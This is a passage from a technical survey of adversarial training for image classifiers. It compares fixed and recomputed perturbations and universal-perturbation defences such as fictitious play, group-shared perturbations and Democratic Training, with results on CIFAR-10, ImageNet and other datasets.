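| Attack computed on | Training perturbations | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested network | Stored | 0.00% | 2.74% | 11.35% |
| The tested network | Changing | 87.09% | 37.97% | 44.28% |
| An undefended network | Stored | 93.91% | 93.88% | 85.19% |
| An undefended network | Changing | 96.19% | 88.04% | 79.48% |
| A PGD-trained network | Stored | 88.12% | 54.81% | 67.41% |
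| A PGD-trained network | Changing | 95.24% | 57.52% | 74.04% |

Training on the stored set did far worse in the white-box tests on all three datasets. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, it did better against perturbations transferred from an undefended network, the kind in the stored set, but worse against those transferred from a PGD-trained network. Wang and Yu draw no general conclusion about which method is better against black-box attacks.

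Training on the stored set was again worse than no defence in one case, a single-step white-box attack on MNIST, where the network trained on it had 2.52% accuracy and an undefended network had 23.70%. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on the stored set was about as accurate as the undefended one under the single-step attack and more accurate under PGD, at 11.35% compared with 1.32%.

Wang and Yu knew that perturbations can leak labels, and in their single-step attack they replaced the true label with the class that the undefended network rated most likely. This probably changed little, since that network classified 99.4% of MNIST test images correctly and was presumably at least as accurate on the training images. The results show only slight signs that the trained networks read labels from perturbations. A network that did so should be more accurate on perturbed images than on clean ones.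 On SVHN, accuracy was 95.32% under single-step attacks from an undefended network and 95.30% on clean images, a negligible difference. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy was lower on perturbed images.

Training on a stored set of adversarial examples can still improve robustness when the attack is recomputed for the finished model. *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) describes a network trained on a single stored copy of perturbed images, because generating them repeatedly took too much computation. On the paper's own robustness score, the network reached 89.13 against perturbations made for the original, undefended model and 78.61 against perturbations regenerated for the network itself, still well above the undefended model's 58.03. The perturbations came from the paper's own test procedure, so the scores are not comparable with accuracies under PGD.

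### Fine-tuning on one fixed perturbation

Yan and Ng (2021), in *Adaptive Modeling Against Adversarial Attacks*, use a fixed perturbation for a different purpose. They start with an adversarially trained network and adjust it separately for each input that it has to classify. Suppose the input $x'$ may already contain an attack, and the network assigns it to class $y'$. The method attacks $x'$ once more to find a nearby input $x''$ that the network assigns to another class $y''$. In about 87% of cases one of these two classes is the correct one. The method then takes training images from both classes, adds the same perturbation

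$$\delta_{\text{fix}}=x''-x'$$

to all of them, fine-tunes the network on the result, and classifies $x'$ again.

On CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $8/255$, the fixed perturbation raised the accuracy of a network trained with a fast single-step method from 46.81% to 64.48%, compared with 61.27% after fine-tuning on fresh perturbations. A PGD-trained network improved more with fresh perturbations, from 47.40% to 54.90%, than with the fixed one, which gave 53.17%. On MNIST, the fixed perturbation helped a network trained with the single-step method but lowered the accuracy of a PGD-trained one from 95.36% to 94.33%. The CIFAR-10 comparison is uncertain because another table in the paper lists the 64.48% under fine-tuning with fresh perturbations.

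Images of both classes receive the same perturbation, so it can't reveal their labels, and this method avoids the problem suspected in the Adult experiment. But it is not obvious why the fixed perturbation should help. In a linear model with a bias, training on shifted inputs changes only the bias, and the adjusted model's output for $x'$ is the old model's output for $x'-\delta_{\text{fix}}$. Adding $\delta_{\text{fix}}$ moves the input towards $y''$, so subtracting it moves the input deeper into $y'$. If the attack had succeeded, the adjusted model would be even more confident in the wrong class.

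Much of the gain may come from the test itself, because Yan and Ng computed the attack on the network before fine-tuning and reused the same attacked images afterwards. Any change to the weights can make an attack designed for the old ones less effective. When they fine-tuned on a random sample of the whole training set, without using the two candidate classes, accuracy still rose from 46.81% to 57.9%.

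A stronger test would let the attacker anticipate the fine-tuning. Yan and Ng argue that this is difficult because the fine-tuning is random. They found that the sign of the input gradient differed for 8.73% of the pixels between two runs on the same image. An attacker who ran the fine-tuning privately would therefore get the sign right for about 91% of the pixels. If the wrong signs were spread evenly over large and small gradients, a single-step attack would keep about 83% of its first-order effect on the loss.

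## Training against perturbations shared by all inputs

A universal perturbation carries no information about the label, because it is the same for images of every class. But if the perturbation is fixed, a model can learn to cancel it, as the bias did in linear regression.

Suppose the labels are $y=x$ and the model predicts $x-\theta$. Adding the same $\delta$, between $-1$ and $1$, to every input makes every error $\delta-\theta$, so the squared loss is $(\theta-\delta)^2$, as in the toy model from the opening section. Training on $\delta=1$ therefore moves $\theta$ to 1 again and leaves the model less robust than it would be with no defence.

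### Fixed pools and repeated rounds

An obvious remedy is to train on several universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) tried this in *Universal adversarial perturbations* with VGG-F, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. They first found a universal perturbation that changed each pixel by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. Its fooling rate, the percentage of validation images on which it changed the network's prediction, was 93.7%.

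They then computed a pool of ten such perturbations and fine-tuned the network for five epochs. Each training image had a 50% chance of receiving a perturbation drawn at random from the pool. When they ran the attack again on the fine-tuned network, the new perturbation had a fooling rate of 76.2%. They repeated the procedure with ten perturbations computed for the fine-tuned network, and the fooling rate rose to 80.0%. Further rounds generally did not bring the fooling rate below 76.2%.

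Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a fixed pool of perturbation directions, but for each image they scaled the perturbation to the smallest size that fooled the classifier. This led to less overfitting than adding the same vector to every image.

Ten directions may be too few. When the researchers computed five universal perturbations for another network, each from a different ordering of the images, the five were nearly at right angles to one another. For a third network, they collected the smallest perturbation that fooled it on each image and found the 100 main directions among these perturbations. A random combination of those directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length. A pool of ten perturbations leaves most of a space with 100 main directions uncovered, and in the linear model a fixed set penalised the weights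 only in the directions it covered.

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, replaced the pool with a generator, a network that turns random numbers into universal perturbations. They trained a generator against a VGG-19 classifier on CIFAR-10, retrained the classifier on the generator's output, and repeated both steps with a new generator each round, for 20 rounds. After each retraining, the classifier correctly classified nearly all images perturbed by the latest generator, but the next generator always produced perturbations that fooled it. Attack success fell by only 25% between the first round and the last, and had stopped falling by the end.

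The toy model suggests why repeated rounds can stall. If training uses only the newest perturbation, $\theta$ moves to 1, the next attack is $-1$, $\theta$ moves to $-1$, and so on. Each refit cancels the latest attack and undoes the defence against the one before. Neither paper tested whether old perturbations became effective again, so this explanation remains a guess for deep networks.

### Fictitious play

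Fictitious play is a method from game theory in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues, 2018) applies it to adversarial training. In the exact version, the attacker looks for the universal perturbation that most raises the average loss of all past classifiers, and the defender trains a new classifier on the clean data and all past perturbations. After training, the defender picks one of the classifiers at random for each prediction.

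In the toy model, the defender only needs to remember earlier rounds. Training starts from $\theta=0$, and the attacker responds to the latest weight, choosing $\delta=1$ when both ends are equally good.

| Perturbations used in each refit | $\theta$ after successive refits |
|---|---|
| The first one, kept throughout | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| The newest one | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Clean data and all perturbations so far | 1/2, 0, 1/4, 0 |

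With memory of past perturbations, each refit sets $\theta$ to the average of the past shifts. These shifts increasingly cancel out, so $\theta$ converges to zero, where the robust loss is lowest. The stored perturbations never change, but each new one added depends on the weights.

Storing every classifier takes too much memory for deep networks, so Pérolat and colleagues train a single network to approximate their average. They compute each new perturbation for this network, add it to the collection, and train for several thousand more updates. Each past classifier would have been trained only on the perturbations available in its own round, so earlier perturbations get more weight. In the tenth round, their formula gives the clean data a weight of 36%, the first perturbation 18%, and the newest less than 1%, so the network adapts slowly to a new attack.

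They tested the network on a newly computed universal perturbation after every round. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, fictitious play produced a more robust network with higher clean accuracy than per-input adversarial training did. Per-input training gave no robustness, which they attribute to the unusually large perturbations.

### Recomputing the perturbation for small groups

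Computing a new universal perturbation at every weight update would be too slow, because it normally requires many images. Mummadi and colleagues compute one for each small group within the batch instead. Let $\rho^{(s)}$ be the average worst-case loss when $s$ inputs have to share a perturbation. Merging two groups takes away the attacker's freedom to treat them differently, so with groups built by repeated merging

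$$\rho_{\text{per-input}}=\rho^{(1)}\ge\rho^{(2)}\ge\rho^{(4)}\ge\dots\ge\rho_{\text{universal}}.$$

Training on larger groups therefore minimises a tighter upper bound on the universal loss, at essentially the same cost as per-input PGD training.

The attacker maximises the average loss over the group. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, has no upper limit, so the attacker could raise the average by making the network extremely confident in a wrong answer on a few images and leaving the others correctly classified. To prevent this, the attacker's loss on each image is capped at $-\log 0.2$, so the attacker gains nothing by pushing the probability of the correct class below 20%.

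The measure of robustness on CIFAR-10 was the size of the smallest universal perturbation found that made 75% of predictions wrong. For an undefended network with 93.25% clean accuracy, this was 14.9 on the 0–255 scale. Training with one perturbation shared by each group of 64 inputs raised it to 22.7 with no loss of accuracy, and to 44.1 with accuracy at about 90%. At equal accuracy, training with a separate perturbation for each input gave values about 5 lower.

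Both methods gave a better trade-off than a pool of ten perturbations or fictitious play. They were also faster, taking 189 seconds per epoch, compared with 3,118 for the pool and 3,840 for fictitious play. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that networks trained on a pool overfit to perturbations that do not change during the optimisation.

Per-input training does not use universal perturbations, yet it defended against them better than training with the pool did. Computing perturbations afresh may therefore matter more than training on the same kind of perturbation as the attack. But the comparison did not isolate the effect of how often perturbations were recomputed, because the methods also used different algorithms to generate them and were not tuned equally. Mummadi and colleagues tried 36 combinations of budget and loss weighting for each of their own variants, but one configuration for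 each older method.

Their result also conflicts with that of Pérolat and colleagues, who found per-input training useless against universal attacks. The two groups used different networks and training schedules, and neither paper explains the discrepancy.

### One perturbation carried through training

Shafahi and colleagues use a single perturbation for all images and never restart it. In the notation of the opening section, with momentum $\mu$ and batch $B$, each iteration goes as follows:

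1. Take the next batch and add the current $\delta$ to every image in it.
2. Average the weight gradient over the perturbed images and combine it with earlier gradients: $g\leftarrow\mu g-\frac1{|B|}\sum_{B}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$.
3. Update the weights: $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta g$.
4. At the new weights, move the perturbation uphill: $\delta\leftarrow\delta+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\frac1{|B|}\sum_{B}\nabla_\delta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big)$.
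5. Project $\delta$ back into the budget and keep it for the next batch.

Like free training, the method starts each batch with a perturbation made for earlier images. Step 4 averages the gradient before taking its sign, so each pixel moves in the direction that raises the average loss, even if this lowers the loss on some images. If $\delta$ starts at zero and the budget is an $\ell_\infty$ box, every coordinate stays at $-\varepsilon$, $0$ or $+\varepsilon$, except in the rare case of a zero gradient.

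Steps 2 and 4 each need a backward pass, so the procedure takes about twice as long as ordinary training. A faster variant computes both gradients in the same pass, before changing the weights. PGD training with seven steps takes about four times as long as the five-step procedure.

The size of the step in $\delta$ matters a great deal. When Shafahi and colleagues used the raw gradient instead of its sign, accuracy was almost the same before and after the update to $\delta$, so the network was training against a very weak attack and ended up relatively vulnerable to universal perturbations.

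They compared the method with per-input training on CIFAR-10, using an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. To test robustness to universal perturbations, they computed a new perturbation for each trained network.

| Training | Clean images | Universal attack | Per-input attack, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Per-input FGSM | 91.42% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
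| Per-input PGD | 87.25% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Carried-over universal perturbation | 93.50% | 91.8% | 17.2% |

The universally trained network is more accurate under universal attack than the PGD-trained one, mainly because its clean accuracy is higher. The attack lowers its accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with about 1.2 for the PGD-trained network. The variant that takes less compute to train has the same clean accuracy, 93.5%, and 86.1% accuracy under universal attack.

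On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 10, an undefended AlexNet had 3.9% accuracy under universal attack. Training with the carried-over perturbation raised this to 42.0%, and the variant that needs less computation raised it to 28.3%. Clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 49.5% with the first method and to 48.4% with the second.

Mummadi and colleagues question whether a perturbation that changes a little at a time can keep up with the weights. In the toy model, it fails to do so when training starts at $\theta=-0.5$ and $\delta=0$, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no momentum. The first iteration moves $\delta$ to 1. From then on, the gradient at $\delta=1$ points upward as long as $\theta<1$, so $\delta$ stays at 1 and $\theta$ converges to 1, as with a fixed perturbation. Once $\theta$ passes zero, the worst shift is $-1$, but local steps from $\delta=1$ cannot reach it.

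Momentum or noisy labels would eventually carry $\theta$ past the point where the gradient changes sign. The perturbation would then switch to $-1$, and $\theta$ would start to follow it. The CIFAR-10 results show no sign that the method got stuck like this. With many images and thousands of pixels, the averaged gradient is less likely to keep pointing toward the same corner of the box.

### Universal and per-input robustness

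The inequality in the opening section implies that a network robust to per-input attacks is also robust to universal ones at the same budget. The PGD-trained network in the table fits this, with 45.8% accuracy under the per-input attack and 86.1% under the universal one.

Accuracy under shared perturbations does not guarantee the same accuracy under per-input perturbations, even in one dimension. Let the inputs be $1$ with label $+1$ and $-1$ with label $-1$, in equal numbers, and let the classifier predict the sign of the input. With a budget of 1.5, a shared shift of $-1.5$ flips the predictions for the positive inputs but leaves the negative ones correctly classified, so accuracy is 50%. A per-input attacker can move every input across zero, which reduces accuracy to zero.

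Mummadi and colleagues point out that an attacker who computes a perturbation for each image can erase the edges of an object in that image, whereas a universal perturbation can only add patterns, because the attacker doesn't know which image it will be applied to. Training on universal perturbations therefore teaches the network mostly to resist added patterns.

The resulting trade-off appeared on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, where the network's task is to label every pixel. The attack was designed to make the network output the labels of one particular street scene, whatever the input. The table gives the perturbation size, on the 0–255 scale, at which at least 95% of the pixels matched this target.

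| Training | Universal attack | Per-input attack |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input perturbations | 62.5 | 11 |
| Perturbations shared by groups of five | 111.7 | 5.9 |

An undefended network needed a universal perturbation of only 19.9. Mummadi and colleagues trained the two defended networks with different perturbation budgets, 8 for per-input perturbations and 30 for shared ones, which made them perform about equally well on clean images. The difference between the two defended networks therefore reflects the budget as well as whether the perturbations were shared.

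### When a single direction is an equilibrium strategy

In the toy model, an attacker who commits to one shift achieves nothing, because the defender can cancel it. The attacker does better by choosing $1$ or $-1$ at random with equal probability, which makes the defender's average loss $\theta^2+1$, which is at least 1. Game theorists call a definite choice a pure strategy and a random one a mixed strategy.

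Choi and Farnia (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Directions*, extend this to general classifiers. Suppose that whenever the defender can use a classifier $f(x)$, it can also use the shifted version $f(x+b)$ for any vector $b$. It can then undo any universal perturbation by choosing $b=-\delta$, so

$$\min_f\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nL\big(f(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)$$

is the same for every $\delta$. They conclude that the game has no Nash equilibrium in which the attacker plays a single nonzero perturbation.

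The theorem's proof shows only that, at such an equilibrium, every perturbation within the budget would cause the same loss as no perturbation. This can happen if the classes are so far apart that some classifier has zero loss under all universal perturbations within the budget. Any of these perturbations is then an equilibrium strategy, even though it does not increase that classifier's loss.

The assumption about shifts also holds exactly for networks with a fully connected first layer, whose biases can cancel any $\delta$. A convolutional layer usually has one bias per filter, shared by all positions in the image, so its biases can't cancel every $\delta$.

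An attacker can prevent the cancellation by fixing only the direction. Choi and Farnia let the perturbation of input $i$ be $\tau_i\delta$, where $\delta$ has unit length and $\tau_i$ can be positive, negative or zero. To make the game tractable, they replace the limit on $|\tau_i|$ with a quadratic penalty on $\tau_i$. For a smooth loss and a strong enough penalty, the attacker's problem is then approximately to maximise

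$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nL\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+c\,\delta^\top G\,\delta,\qquad G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\,g_i^\top,$$

where $g_i=\nabla_xL(f(x_i),y_i)$ and $c>0$ is a constant. The best direction for a given classifier is the top eigenvector of $G$, the line along which the input gradients are largest on average. Reversing $\delta$ changes nothing, so the defender can't defeat the attack with a shift. It has to reduce its sensitivity along the whole line.

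The classifier and the direction depend on each other, so an equilibrium is not guaranteed. The proof first allows the attacker to mix several directions, which replaces $\delta\delta^\top$ with an average of such matrices. The objective is linear in that average. A standard minimax theorem then guarantees an equilibrium if the matrices $\bar L\,I+c\,G$ for all available classifiers form a convex and compact set, where $\bar L$ is the average clean loss. The attacker puts all its weight on the top eigenvectors of $G$. If the top eigenvector is unique for every classifier that is optimal against the best direction, the attacker needs only that one direction. If up to $r$ eigenvectors share the largest eigenvalue, the attacker may have to mix directions within an $r$-dimensional space.

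Choi and Farnia assume the convexity condition, which is strong, without deriving it for neural networks. They did find a unique top direction in each trained network they examined. Perturbations along these directions were also strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation along one of them changed 84.7% of a ResNet-18's predictions, compared with 59.5% for an ordinary gradient-based universal perturbation of the same size.

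They did not train networks on these directions. Even at an equilibrium, ordinary training would be guaranteed to find the robust classifier only if the defender's best response were unique, as it was in the linear game. Training would still have to choose each $\tau_i$, so only part of the attack would be fixed. The pool of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues similarly combined fixed directions with a separate size for each image, and it gave only modest robustness.

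### Democratic Training

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) defends against universal attacks without computing any universal perturbations. It starts from an observation about the hidden layers. If $p_k$ is the share of neuron $k$ in a layer's activity, after a softmax that makes the shares add up to 1, the entropy of the layer is

$$H=-\sum_kp_k\log p_k.$$

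Entropy is low when a few neurons dominate. In the deep layers of the networks tested, images with a universal perturbation produced clearly lower entropy than clean ones. Sun and colleagues infer that the perturbation contains a few strong features that outweigh the image's own features.

The method fine-tunes an existing network on at most 5% of its training data. For each batch, it computes a new perturbation for each image, searching within the budget for one that lowers the entropy of a late layer. It then trains on both the clean and the altered images with their correct labels. The search doesn't use the labels, unlike the attacks suspected of leaking them in the Adult experiment.

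Averaged over seven image classifiers, the success rate of targeted universal attacks fell from 79.4% to 2.8%. A targeted attack succeeds when the network predicts the attacker's chosen class. Accuracy under attack rose from 12.6% to 69.3%, and clean accuracy fell by about 2 points.

Sun and colleagues also compared a fixed pool with fresh per-input perturbations, using the same number of clean images for fine-tuning. They assumed that the defender knew the attacker's target class, and the pool contained ten universal perturbations aimed at that class. The table gives averages over six networks, including one for TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions on clean and perturbed images.

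| Perturbations used in fine-tuning | Attack success | Accuracy under attack | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool, target class known | 22.3% | 47.6% | 0.0 points |
| Fresh PGD, target class known | 16.7% | 46.4% | −10.4 points |
| Fresh PGD, no target class | 45.5% | 29.5% | −16.8 points |
| TRADES | 2.2% | 81.6% | −11.0 points |

Here the fixed pool did about as well as fresh PGD with the same knowledge of the target, and it didn't reduce clean accuracy. Without that knowledge, fresh PGD did much worse than the pool. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the refresh interval, because the pool's perturbations were universal and the fresh ones were specific to each input.

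The test may also favour the pool. Sun and colleagues do not say in the main text whether they recomputed the universal perturbations for the fine-tuned networks. If they reused perturbations made for the original networks, the table measures resistance to old attacks, which training on a fixed pool provides. Hayes and Danezis's classifiers resisted nearly all the perturbations they were trained on but still failed against new ones.
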